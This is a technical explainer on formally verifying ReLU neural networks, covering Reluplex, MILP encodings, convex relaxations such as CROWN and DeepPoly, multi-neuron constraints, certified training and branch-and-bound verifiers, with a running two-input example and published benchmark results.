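Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can also choose whether each ReLU is active or inactive. They combine a solver for true-or-false logic with one for arithmetic, so they accept each ReLU's disjunction directly and need no bounds to express it. Gokavarapu shows that, when valid bounds are available, the SMT encoding has a solution exactly when the MILP does. However, a general SMT solver may try the cases one by one.

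The Reluplex solver of Katz and colleagues postpones the choice. It builds on the simplex method, which keeps a value for every variable so that the equations always hold, though some values may lie outside their bounds. Simplex moves one such variable back within its bounds, adjusts others to keep the equations true, and repeats. Reluplex also lets z differ temporarily from max(0, s), then corrects either z or s.

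Take the running example with the query y ≥ 1.5, which has a solution. All values start at zero.

| Repair | x1 | x2 | s1 | s2 | z1 | z2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y is too small: raise it, using z1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| s1 and z1 disagree: raise s1, using x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| x1 is too large: lower it, using x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
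| s2 and z2 disagree: lower s2, using x1 and x2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the last row, every value is within its bounds and both ReLU constraints hold, so (0.75, 0.75) is a solution. The search found it without fixing in advance which units were active.

For y ≥ 2.5, no sequence of repairs can succeed. After five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into a case with s ≥ 0 and a case with s ≤ 0. If the first unit is inactive, then y = z2 ≤ 2. If it is active, a split on the second unit gives y = s1 ≤ 2 when that unit is inactive and y = 2x1 ≤ 2 when it is active. All three cases contradict y ≥ 2.5.

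Reluplex also derives new bounds from the equations, and these can fix a ReLU as active or inactive without a split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the 300 ReLUs was often enough to fix the rest. When two derived bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction and undoes every split made since.

The 41 proofs of the first ACAS Xu property took about 1.5 million splits, an average of about 37,000 per network, which is far fewer than the 2^300 possible patterns. The two properties about an intruder straight ahead were easier. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested, taking about eight hours for one and three and a half for the other. It timed out on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

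Robustness queries took much longer as the input set grew. Let δ be the radius of the input box here, not a 0/1 variable. Around one of five test points, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same within δ = 0.01, while the query with δ = 0.1 took four hours. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once by placing two copies of a network side by side and limiting the distance between their inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and lets the inputs range beyond a small box, and it worked only for small networks.

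Before these experiments, they had compared Reluplex with other solvers on eight simple ACAS Xu queries that each had a solution, with a limit of four hours per query. Two SMT solvers found none of the solutions, and two others found two each. The commercial solver Gurobi found three, each within about a second, but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds each.

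This seems to conflict with the results of Tjeng and colleagues, who also used Gurobi and report that their method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, but the tasks were different. Theirs was to find the distance to the nearest adversarial example for MNIST networks with two or three layers of 20 units. They also took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the hardware may have differed too. Their experiments show that the choice of bounds alone can change the running time by a factor of 1,000, so a poor result for "MILP" may reflect one encoding more than the approach in general.

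Katz and colleagues expected their method to extend to other piecewise linear layers, such as max pooling. Its successor, Marabou, supports these layers but isn't among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition.

### Asking for the largest or the smallest value

An MILP can also have an objective, so the same encoding answers questions that begin with "how much". Three of them come up often:

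- **The smallest margin.** Minimise 2.5 − y over the square. This gives the known margin of 0.5. A negative answer would be the worst violation.
- **The largest safe region.** Minimise the distance t from a seed to an input that violates the property. For the seed (−0.5, 0.1) and the target y ≥ 0.2, a single MILP sets δ1 = 1 and δ2 = 0 and finds the exact distance, 0.3.
- **The best decision.** Let some of the network's inputs be choices that someone has to make, add the other constraints on those choices, and optimise the quantity of interest.

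Anderson and colleagues describe applications of the last kind. In reinforcement learning, a network may predict the cost of an action, and the solver looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost. A solver can also optimise a quantity that is hard to write as a formula but that a network has learned from data. Huchette and colleagues also list embedding trained networks in larger decision problems among the main uses of these encodings.

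Throughout the search, the solver keeps the best solution found so far and a proven limit on how good any solution can be. When the solution's value reaches the limit, the solution is optimal. If time runs out first, the true optimum can be better than that solution by at most the difference between its value and the limit. The local searches in the previous section don't provide such a limit.

### A power grid with a trained safety check

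Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, asked all three kinds of question about networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. In their first case, "safe" means that generators and lines stay within their limits even if any one of six transmission lines fails. The usual way to check this is to simulate each failure. A network can classify the state far faster (about 1,000 times faster in a similar test on another grid), but operators need to know where they can rely on its answers.

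The grid is a standard nine-node test system with an added wind farm of up to 300 MW. The neural network has four inputs, each scaled to [0, 1]: the outputs of two generators, one uncertain load and the wind power. A third generator supplies the remaining power, so its output follows from the other values. The network has three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and classified 98.3% of the test cases correctly. A second version, with 80% of the weights set to zero and the rest retrained, reached 97.8%.

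To find the largest safe region around the state in which all four inputs are zero, they minimised the distance from that state to an input that the network classifies as unsafe. They count a tie between the two scores as unsafe, so a non-strict inequality expresses the condition exactly. For the sparse network, the minimum distance was 32.7% of the input range, so solving the MILP proved that the network classifies every input closer than that as safe. But the real grid has an unsafe state at 31.7%, which means the network makes the dangerous mistake of classifying that state as safe.

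The third question was how much wind power the grid can take while the network still classifies it as safe. Optimising the grid model directly gives 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity, or 277.5 MW. The MILP first gave 97.4% for the dense network and 99.12% for the sparse one. Its solutions set the other generation and the variable load to zero, so the third generator would have had to absorb the surplus, which it can't do. Adding the third generator's limits as a linear constraint on the inputs lowered the answers to 90.3% and 89.0%, which are slightly conservative.

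This problem is likely to arise whenever an optimiser searches over a trained network's inputs. The optimiser can choose any impossible input that the constraints allow, and the network's output for it may be arbitrary. Testing the network on realistic cases won't reveal this.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used the smallest-margin question to improve the network. They searched for small input changes that flip the classification, then ran the grid model on each changed input to check whether the network was wrong or the state really had crossed from safe to unsafe. Only the network's errors count as adversarial examples. They found 1,152 of these near the training points and retrained the sparse network with them, and its test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

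Sparsity mattered more for speed than better bounds did. With the third generator's limits included, the solver took 473 seconds to answer the safe-region question on the dense network and 2.1 seconds on the sparse one. Bounds from interval arithmetic cut the sparse network's time to 1.6 seconds but raised the dense network's to 818. Tighter bounds improve the relaxation, but they can also change the solver's search path, which on a single problem may add more time than the better relaxation saves.

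For a 162-node grid, the classifier had 17 inputs and four layers of 100 ReLUs. The solver had to find the smallest change in the inputs, starting from zero generation, that the network classified as safe. It found no answer for the dense network in 50 minutes. For the sparse network, it took 22 seconds to find a distance of 65.2% of the input range, compared with 66.2% for the grid itself.

### Exact MILPs in 2026 verifiers

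Exact MILPs are still used, but mostly as one component of a larger tool. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, relies mainly on branch and bound with fast relaxations that run on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it also uses an MILP, according to the tool's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. The MILP's bounds l and u come from the tool's own relaxation, which it tightens by gradient ascent. This is an example of what Tjeng and colleagues had suggested, combining their encoding with other ways of computing bounds.

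α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, also lists one, and for ACT, in tenth place, it is optional. That doesn't show that either of them solves MILPs, since Gurobi solves ordinary LPs as well.

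## Relaxed encodings that replace the choice with a convex set

A relaxation replaces the choice between active and inactive at each unstable ReLU with a convex set that contains both cases, so the whole network becomes one LP. The LP is much easier to solve than the MILP, but it can have spurious solutions.

### The triangle

Suppose a unit's pre-activation s lies between l < 0 and u > 0. If we plot z against s, the ReLU follows two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both segments is the triangle with these three points as its corners, and its sides are

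- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The third side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The three inequalities imply l ≤ s ≤ u, so the bounds need no separate constraints. Stable units keep their exact equations. Letting δ take any value in [0, 1] in the big-M encoding gives the same triangle.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed these inequalities to give an SMT-style search a linear approximation of the whole network. He also used LPs to repeatedly tighten l and u, since narrower bounds make smaller triangles.

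In the running example, both units have l = −2 and u = 2, so the third side is z ≤ s/2 + 1 and the LP's largest y is 3, as before. This proves y ≤ 3 for the real network, because the triangles contain every input-output pair of the real ReLUs. But the query y ≥ 2.5 still has spurious solutions, such as the input (1, 0) with both units at 1.5, so the LP does not prove the property.

The largest possible error for a unit occurs at s = 0, where the triangle allows z up to −ul/(u − l) and the real output is 0. This maximum error is 1 for the units above and less than 0.1 for a unit with l = −2 and u = 0.1, so a unit that is almost stable adds little error.

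Errors grow with depth because later layers receive wrong values and also wider bounds, which enlarge their own triangles. Take the second-layer unit from the previous section, with pre-activation s3 = y − 2.5. It is never active in the network, so it always outputs 0, but its upper bound from the LP is 0.5, so its triangle allows an output of 0.5. If the next layer multiplies this output by 10, the error becomes 5.

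### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

The verifier needs l and u for a unit before it can write down the triangle, and solving two LPs per unit to find them takes too long in a large network. Bound propagation avoids the LP solver by bounding each unstable unit's output with one linear function from above and one from below. The upper function is the triangle's long side. The lower one is αs, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the triangle's two lower sides.

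To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each z with its upper function if its weight is positive, and with its lower function if its weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of pre-activations plus a constant.
3. Write each pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and go back to step 2 until only the inputs remain.
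4. Evaluate the result at the corner of the input box where it is largest.

For a lower bound, the two functions swap roles in step 2, and step 4 uses the corner where the result is smallest.

The running example takes one pass in each direction. Both output weights are positive, so

y = z1 + z2 ≤ (s1/2 + 1) + (s2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

which is the LP's answer without an LP. In the other direction, with slopes α1 and α2,

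y ≥ α1s1 + α2s2 = (α1 + α2)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2.

The smallest value on the square is −2 times the larger slope. Slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 give only y ≥ −2.

Many published methods differ mainly in how they choose α, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. FastLin gives the lower function the same slope as the upper one, here 1/2, so its bound would be y ≥ −1. CROWN adapts the slope to each unit. It usually uses 0 if −l ≥ u and 1 otherwise, to minimize the area between the two lines. A different group developed DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN according to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

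The smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. Suppose the running example had a copy of its first unit, with output z1′, and we wanted a lower bound on z1 − z1′. The true value is always 0. Propagation gives

z1 − z1′ ≥ αs1 − (s1/2 + 1) = (α − 1/2)s1 − 1.

For s1 between −2 and 2, this is at least −2 if α is 0 or 1, but at least −1 if α is 1/2. The best slope therefore depends on which quantity we are bounding. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN can stop at any time without losing soundness. Here it would find α = 1/2, which gives −1, the best bound the triangle LP can prove.

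Computing each layer's bounds requires a backward pass through all earlier layers, so the number of layer-by-layer steps grows with the square of the depth. The passes are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how much better such methods could become. They defined a family of relaxations that treat each nonlinear layer separately, with a convex function below it and a concave function above it. Interval arithmetic, FastLin, CROWN and DeepPoly all belong to this family. For ReLUs its tightest member is the triangle, because no smaller convex set contains the unit's graph. (For max pooling, Ehlers's constraints are not the tightest. If two values a and b lie in [0, 1], his upper constraint is z ≤ a + b, which allows z = 2 at a = b = 1.)

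The family also includes verifiers that solve a dual problem, an equivalent problem with variables attached to the constraints. Some of these start from the original network without relaxing it first. Even so, Salman and colleagues prove that, for ReLUs and other common activation functions, their best bound equals that of the tightest relaxation in the family. This shared limit is called the convex relaxation barrier.

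Theory doesn't show how far fast methods fall short of the limit, and so how much they could still improve. The team therefore computed the limit itself. Their procedure, LP-ALL, finds the bounds of every hidden unit by solving triangle LPs, layer by layer, and then solves the final LPs for the classifier's scores. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. By comparison, LP-GREEDY, a fast propagation method, needs no LP solver.

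The next table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. "Robust error" is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. A MILP solver with a one-hour limit computed the true value, or a range if it timed out on some images. The last two columns show the share of images that each relaxation failed to certify.

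| Training | ε | Ordinary error | True robust error | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, LP-ALL fails to certify at least 12.93% of the images even though the network is robust on them. It improves on LP-GREEDY by 8.7 percentage points, but most of the gap remains.

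A second experiment measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the distances found by projected gradient descent were 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the relaxations could certify. With certified training the factor was below 1.5, and on CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. This experiment used only ten images per dataset, and some of the gap may come from the attack, which can miss closer examples. The table is stronger evidence because the MILP results bound the true error.

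The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each activation function separately, given its bounds. Salman and colleagues list semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation, among the methods it doesn't cover. Semidefinite programming can account for interactions between units in a layer, but its bounds are sometimes looser than the triangle's. Salman and colleagues also suggest combining relaxations with a search that splits unstable units. Two other approaches keep the linear constraints and add information to them.

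### Including the inputs of a unit

The triangle depends only on s, so it gives the same bounds on z for all inputs with the same s. For instance, s1 = 1 at both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the triangle allows z1 up to 1.5 at both points. A tighter relaxation also uses the ranges of the individual inputs.

For the first unit, the two additional inequalities are

z1 ≤ 1 + x1 and z1 ≤ 1 + x2.

Both are easy to check. If the unit is inactive, z1 = 0, and neither right-hand side is ever negative on the square. If it is active, z1 = x1 + x2, and neither input exceeds 1. The triangle's upper side, s1/2 + 1, is the average of these two right-hand sides, so their minimum is at least as tight everywhere and strictly tighter unless x1 = x2. The same reasoning for the second unit gives z2 ≤ 1 + x1 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding up one inequality from each unit gives

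y ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2.

This is the true maximum, whereas the triangle relaxation gave 3. The query y ≥ 2.5 is now infeasible, so a single LP proves the property on the whole square without splitting into cases.

Anderson and colleagues had already found an MILP encoding whose LP relaxation is this tight, at the price of an extra variable per unit. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, remove that variable and describe the smallest convex set for a unit together with its input box. Let tᵢ say how far input i has moved across its range, from 0 at the end that makes s smallest to 1 at the end that makes s largest. Let cᵢ be the amount by which the full move raises s, and let u be the largest possible s on the box. Each upper inequality comes from an order of the inputs:

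1. Start with u and subtract the cᵢ one by one, for as long as the remainder stays at or above zero.
2. Call the set of subtracted inputs I, the remainder r, and the next input in the order h.
3. The inequality is z ≤ r·t_h + the sum of cᵢtᵢ over all i in I.

For the first unit of the running example, c1 = c2 = 2 and u = 2. Starting with x1 leaves a remainder of 0, so the inequality is z1 ≤ 2t1, which is z1 ≤ 1 + x1. Starting with x2 gives the other inequality.

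A unit can have up to 1,260 of these inequalities with ten inputs and about 5 × 10^30 with a hundred, but the solver needs only those that its current solution violates. Sorting the inputs by their current tᵢ, smallest first, gives the tightest inequality at that point, and a refined version of this search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. At the spurious solution (1, 0), t1 = 1 and t2 = 0.5, so x2 comes first and the resulting inequality is z1 ≤ 1 + x2. Its right side equals 1 at this point, which excludes z1 = 1.5. The same method gives z2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the second unit, and adding both inequalities lowers the LP's maximum from 3 to 2.

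The improvement can be much larger for units with more inputs. Suppose a unit adds n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half are set to 1 and the other half to −1. The sum is 0, but the triangle allows an output of n/2. The new inequalities allow only 0, because the point is a corner of the box, where they are always exact.

In deeper layers, a unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, which rarely fill a box. In the running example, z1 and z2 each range over [0, 2], but their sum never exceeds 2. Suppose a second-layer unit computes max(0, z1 + z2 − 1), whose true maximum is 1. Its input box contains z1 = z2 = 2, which the network never produces, and to cover that corner the new inequalities must allow an output of 1.5 at z1 = z2 = 1. The plain triangle is tighter here if solving an LP has already bounded the pre-activation above by 1. A verifier should therefore keep both sets of constraints.

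Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. OptC2V starts with the triangle LP and adds violated inequalities in three rounds. FastC2V is a propagation method that replaces some units' upper functions with better ones. They tested both on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of MNIST images verified and the average time per image.

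| Method | 6 × 100, ε = 0.026 | 9 × 200, ε = 0.015 | Small convolutional, ε = 0.12 | Large convolutional, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Triangle LPs | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 771 (102 s) |
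| Images no attack could break | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 |

(6 × 100 means six layers of 100 units. The large convolutional network had certified training.)

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LPs on six of the seven networks in the study, and in much less time. A fast method can therefore get past the barrier that took 22 CPU-years to measure. But on the normally trained networks, there is still a large gap between the number of images verified and the number that might be robust. On the first of these networks, OptC2V verified only about half of the images that might be robust.

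### Joint constraints on several units

Constraining each unit separately can also allow impossible combinations of outputs, even when the constraints include the unit's inputs. At the input (0, 0), the inequalities for the first unit and for its copy each allow any output from 0 to 1, so they permit z1 = 0 and z1′ = 1, although the two outputs are always equal. Only a constraint that involves both units can rule this out.

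In the running example, s1 + s2 = 2x1 and s1 − s2 = 2x2, so |s1| + |s2| can't exceed 2. Given this fact, the tightest linear upper bound on the sum of the two outputs is

z1 + z2 ≤ (s1 + s2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1.

The joint constraint y ≤ x1 + 1 is valid because y is a convex function of the inputs. A linear function that is at least as large as y at all four corners of the square is therefore at least as large throughout the square, and x1 + 1 equals y at the corners. The maximum is again 2. At the origin, the joint constraint allows y = 1, while the separate inequalities of the two units allow 2. The joint constraint is tighter only because s1 and s2 are connected. If the verifier used only the range [−2, 2] for each, the smallest convex set for the pair would be the two triangles combined.

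The first method of this kind, kPoly from 2019, forms groups of up to k unstable units in a layer and computes constraints for each group. PRIMA (2022) approximates the convex set for each group so that a verifier can handle many more groups. On the four networks in the table above, kPoly verified 441, 506, 347 and 736 images, against 429, 528, 436 and 771 for OptC2V. Neither method was better on all four, and since they use different information, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them.

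Computing joint constraints for every group of units takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them only for two or three units in one layer. They choose the units whose separate relaxations seem to loosen the output bound the most, using a score adapted from methods that decide which unit to split. Each constraint adds or subtracts the units' outputs, and the number of sign combinations grows from 4 for two units to 20 for three and 72 for four.

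In the paper's worked example, a small network has four unstable units, and the property to prove is that its output is never negative. DeepPoly bounds the output to [−0.15, 40.1], which is slightly too loose to prove the property. Adding eight joint constraints on two of the units tightens the range to [0.1, 26.1], which proves it. Covering all four units takes twelve constraints and gives the same range.

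Shmuel and Katz added the method to the Marabou verifier and ran 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone, 301 with the partial method, and 94 when it computed joint constraints for nearly all units. Marabou adds the new constraints only once, before it starts to split cases, so the partial method's gain over DeepPoly came from a better initial relaxation.

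The gains varied a lot between networks. On a network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries and DeepPoly solved 33. On a network that mixes ReLUs with sign functions and max pooling, both solved 18 of 36. On another with products and softmax, the version that covers nearly all units solved all 36 queries and the partial method solved 29, so a fuller set of constraints can help. The comparison covers only methods within Marabou and doesn't include the verifiers that led the 2026 competition.

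### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Many ReLU networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one and loose on another. Baader and colleagues therefore ask whether a function has any network for which a given relaxation gives the exact minimum and maximum on every input box.

For functions of one input, whether a network with exact bounds exists depends on the method. The function |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gets an upper bound of 2. The triangles give (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which is exact. Mirman and co-authors had already proved that no network for |x| gives exact bounds under interval arithmetic. The table shows which piecewise linear functions have a network with exact bounds.

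| Relaxation | Inputs | Monotone | Convex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | one | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | one | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | one | yes | yes | open |
| Joint constraints on all units of a layer | one | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | several | no | no | no |

With two or more inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even for some functions that are both convex and monotone (last row). For example, no finite ReLU network for max(x1, x2) has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is surprising because evaluating a monotone function at two corners of a box is enough to bound it there.

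The usual network for the maximum of two inputs computes x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that constraining the ReLU's output jointly with x1 and x2 gives the exact bound. The ReLU is then at most 1 − x2, so the network's output is at most 1. Grouping unstable units, as kPoly does, wouldn't help because this network has only one. Mao et al. nest this network to get exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs.

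Their main result, however, is that even a relaxation that computes the smallest convex set for an entire layer can be wrong by any amount. In one example, two inputs in [−1, 1] feed two ReLUs with outputs a and b, and later layers compute |a − 1| + |b − 1|. The network can produce (a, b) = (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a convex set that contains these points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the later layers give 0. But the network can't produce (1, 1), and the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error as large as one likes. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, because the possible values of (z1, z2) fill a triangle, which is already convex.

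A relaxation that covers all L layers jointly is exact, but if it covers only a fixed share of them at a time, the error can be arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues prove this by adding layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no group of layers is long enough to connect the two parts of the example. They have formalised the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them.

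For any input polyhedron, every ReLU network can be rewritten as another network with the same outputs on which the best single-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range. Because building these layers requires already knowing that range, the result doesn't provide a verification method.

These theorems all either concern the worst-case network or require exactness on every box. A verifier only needs a bound tight enough to prove the property for the given network and box. In the running example, any upper bound on y between 2 and 2.5 proves y ≤ 2.5.

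### Training networks that loose bounds can verify

Fast relaxations are of little use for networks trained without regard to verification, since they fail on so many robust images. If the developers can still choose the weights, they can look for a network on which a loose bound is good enough.

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make its properties easier to prove. The running example shows how this can have a drawback. Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4, which doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5. Reducing both output weights from 1 to 0.625 lowers the interval bound to 2.5 and completes the proof. But the original network already satisfied the property, and the change reduces every positive output by 37.5% only to make the proof easier.

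The networks that Salman and colleagues tested show both effects. With certified training at ε = 0.1, LP-GREEDY failed to certify 18.32% of the images, while the true robust error was 14.45%. The gap between these figures was far larger for the other networks. The ordinary error was 4.09%, compared with 3.33% for adversarial training at the same ε and 2.05% for normal training. At ε = 0.3 the triangle bound was almost exact, but the network misclassified 39.22% of unchanged digits. A larger architecture can do much better at that radius. On the large convolutional network in the table by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, DeepPoly alone verified 652 images, or 78% of those on which no attack succeeded. It verified 19% on the normally trained 6 × 100 network, with a radius less than a tenth as large.

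The loss of accuracy has been worse on photographs. The certified CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues verified misclassified most of the unchanged images. Training methods have improved, but in 2023 Baader and colleagues still described the accuracy gap as wide and poorly understood.

Interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation, has surprisingly worked best for training, and all the leading methods that Baader and colleagues list are based on it. One explanation they cite, from Jovanović and co-authors in 2022, is that tighter relaxations make the training loss harder to minimise. The loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, or be too sensitive to such changes. Of the relaxations compared, only intervals avoid both problems. However, interval training restricts the weights severely, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

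It isn't clear how much of this loss is unavoidable. Baader and co-authors proved earlier that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed set and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. Accurate networks with nearly exact interval bounds therefore exist, but they may be enormous, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to train them. Mao and colleagues suggest training with joint constraints on several units instead, because these can be exact for functions that the triangle can't bound exactly. They leave practical algorithms to future work.

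## Branch and bound: fixing some units and relaxing the rest

In the running example, a single triangle LP proves only y ≤ 3. A separate LP for each pattern proves y ≤ 2.5, but a large network has too many patterns for that. Branch and bound fixes the states of a few units and relaxes the others, then fixes more units only where the bound is still too weak.

A partial pattern fixes the states of only some units and covers every full pattern that agrees with it. In a network with 300 unstable units, a partial pattern that fixes ten of them covers 2^290 full patterns. If a single bound shows that the partial pattern's relaxation contains no violation, then none of those full patterns contains one either, because the relaxation allows both states of every unfixed unit.

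### The search tree

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe the search as a loop. For the property y ≤ 2.5, it works like this:

1. Start a list with the empty pattern, which fixes no units.
2. Take a partial pattern from the list and compute an upper bound on y, using the exact equations for fixed units and a relaxation for unstable ones.
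3. If the bound is at most 2.5, close the pattern and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the bound is largest. If the output exceeds 2.5, this input is a counterexample and the search stops.
5. If it doesn't, choose an unstable unit that the pattern leaves open. Add two patterns to the list, one with this unit active and one with it inactive.

If the list runs empty, the property is proved. The search always ends, because each split fixes one more unit.

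The running example takes five bounds:

| Fixed units | Upper bound on y | Largest value on the square | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1 + 2 | 3 | split unit 1 |
| unit 1 inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| unit 1 active | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | split unit 2 |
| unit 1 active, unit 2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |
| both active | 2x1 | 2 | closed |

The three closed patterns are the leaves of the search tree, and they cover all four activation patterns. The leaf with unit 1 inactive covers two of them, because the search closed it without splitting unit 2. With only two units this saves nothing, since checking all four patterns directly would have taken four LPs. In a larger network, a leaf near the top of the tree can cover an enormous number of patterns.

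If the property holds, the search has to close every leaf, so the order in which it visits them makes little difference. If the property is false, the search can find a counterexample much sooner with a good order.

MILP solvers search in the same way, solving an LP at each node. α,β-CROWN usually replaces the LP with bound propagation, which can process thousands of partial patterns at a time on a graphics processor. It also tries to avoid the search. In the experiments in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the tool first ran an adversarial attack, then tried to prove the property with bound propagation alone, and started branching only if both failed.

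### How β-CROWN uses the split constraints

Fixing a unit as active replaces its relaxation with z = s and limits the search to inputs with s ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation uses the equation but not the inequality, because its last step evaluates the bound at a corner of the input box even if that corner violates s ≥ 0.

This did no harm in the tree above, but it matters for a lower bound on y. With unit 1 active, z1 = s1 and z2 ≥ 0 give y ≥ x1 + x2, which is −2 at the corner (−1, −1). But s1 is also −2 there, so unit 1 isn't active. The split gives a worse bound than the relaxation without any split, which gave y ≥ 0.

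β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, brings the inequality back with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0. When s1 ≥ 0, the product βs1 is never negative, so subtracting it from a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound:

y ≥ s1 − βs1 = (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

The smallest value of the right-hand side on the square is −2|1 − β|. This is −2 at β = 0 and rises to 0, the exact minimum, at β = 1.

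For a unit fixed as inactive, the constraint is s ≤ 0, so the method adds βs instead. For upper bounds, the signs reverse. Each fixed unit adds only one term to the backward pass, which makes the method fast. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the β values by gradient ascent along with the slopes α. With the best values of α and β, the bound equals that of the triangle LP with the split constraints, provided both use the same l and u for each unit.

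Gradient ascent may stop before it reaches those values. This is a problem at a leaf where every unit is fixed, because there is nothing left to split. If both units of the running example are active, y = 2x1, and the lower bound with two multipliers is

−|2 − β1 − β2| − |β1 − β2|.

The bound reaches the true minimum, 0, only at β1 = β2 = 1. If the ascent stops when both are 0.9, the bound is −0.2, which is too weak to prove y ≥ −0.1. A verifier that stopped here would be incomplete even though no relaxation error remains. Solving an ordinary LP for that leaf gives the true minimum and so proves y ≥ −0.1 there.

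### Choosing the unit to split

In the running example, the two units are equally good choices for branching. In a large network, a poor choice near the top of the tree can leave two subproblems that are each about as hard as the original.

The most common rule, BaBSR, uses each unit's bounds and the network's biases to estimate how much splitting that unit would improve the overall bound. FSB uses BaBSR to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes the resulting bounds. Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead instead of one. This takes longer, so they do it only near the top of the tree and then switch to a faster rule.

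For the Marabou verifier, they score a split by how many other units it makes stable. If it stabilises a units in one branch and b in the other, the score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

A split with five in each branch scores about 2.3, while a split with nine in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because the verifier has to finish both branches.

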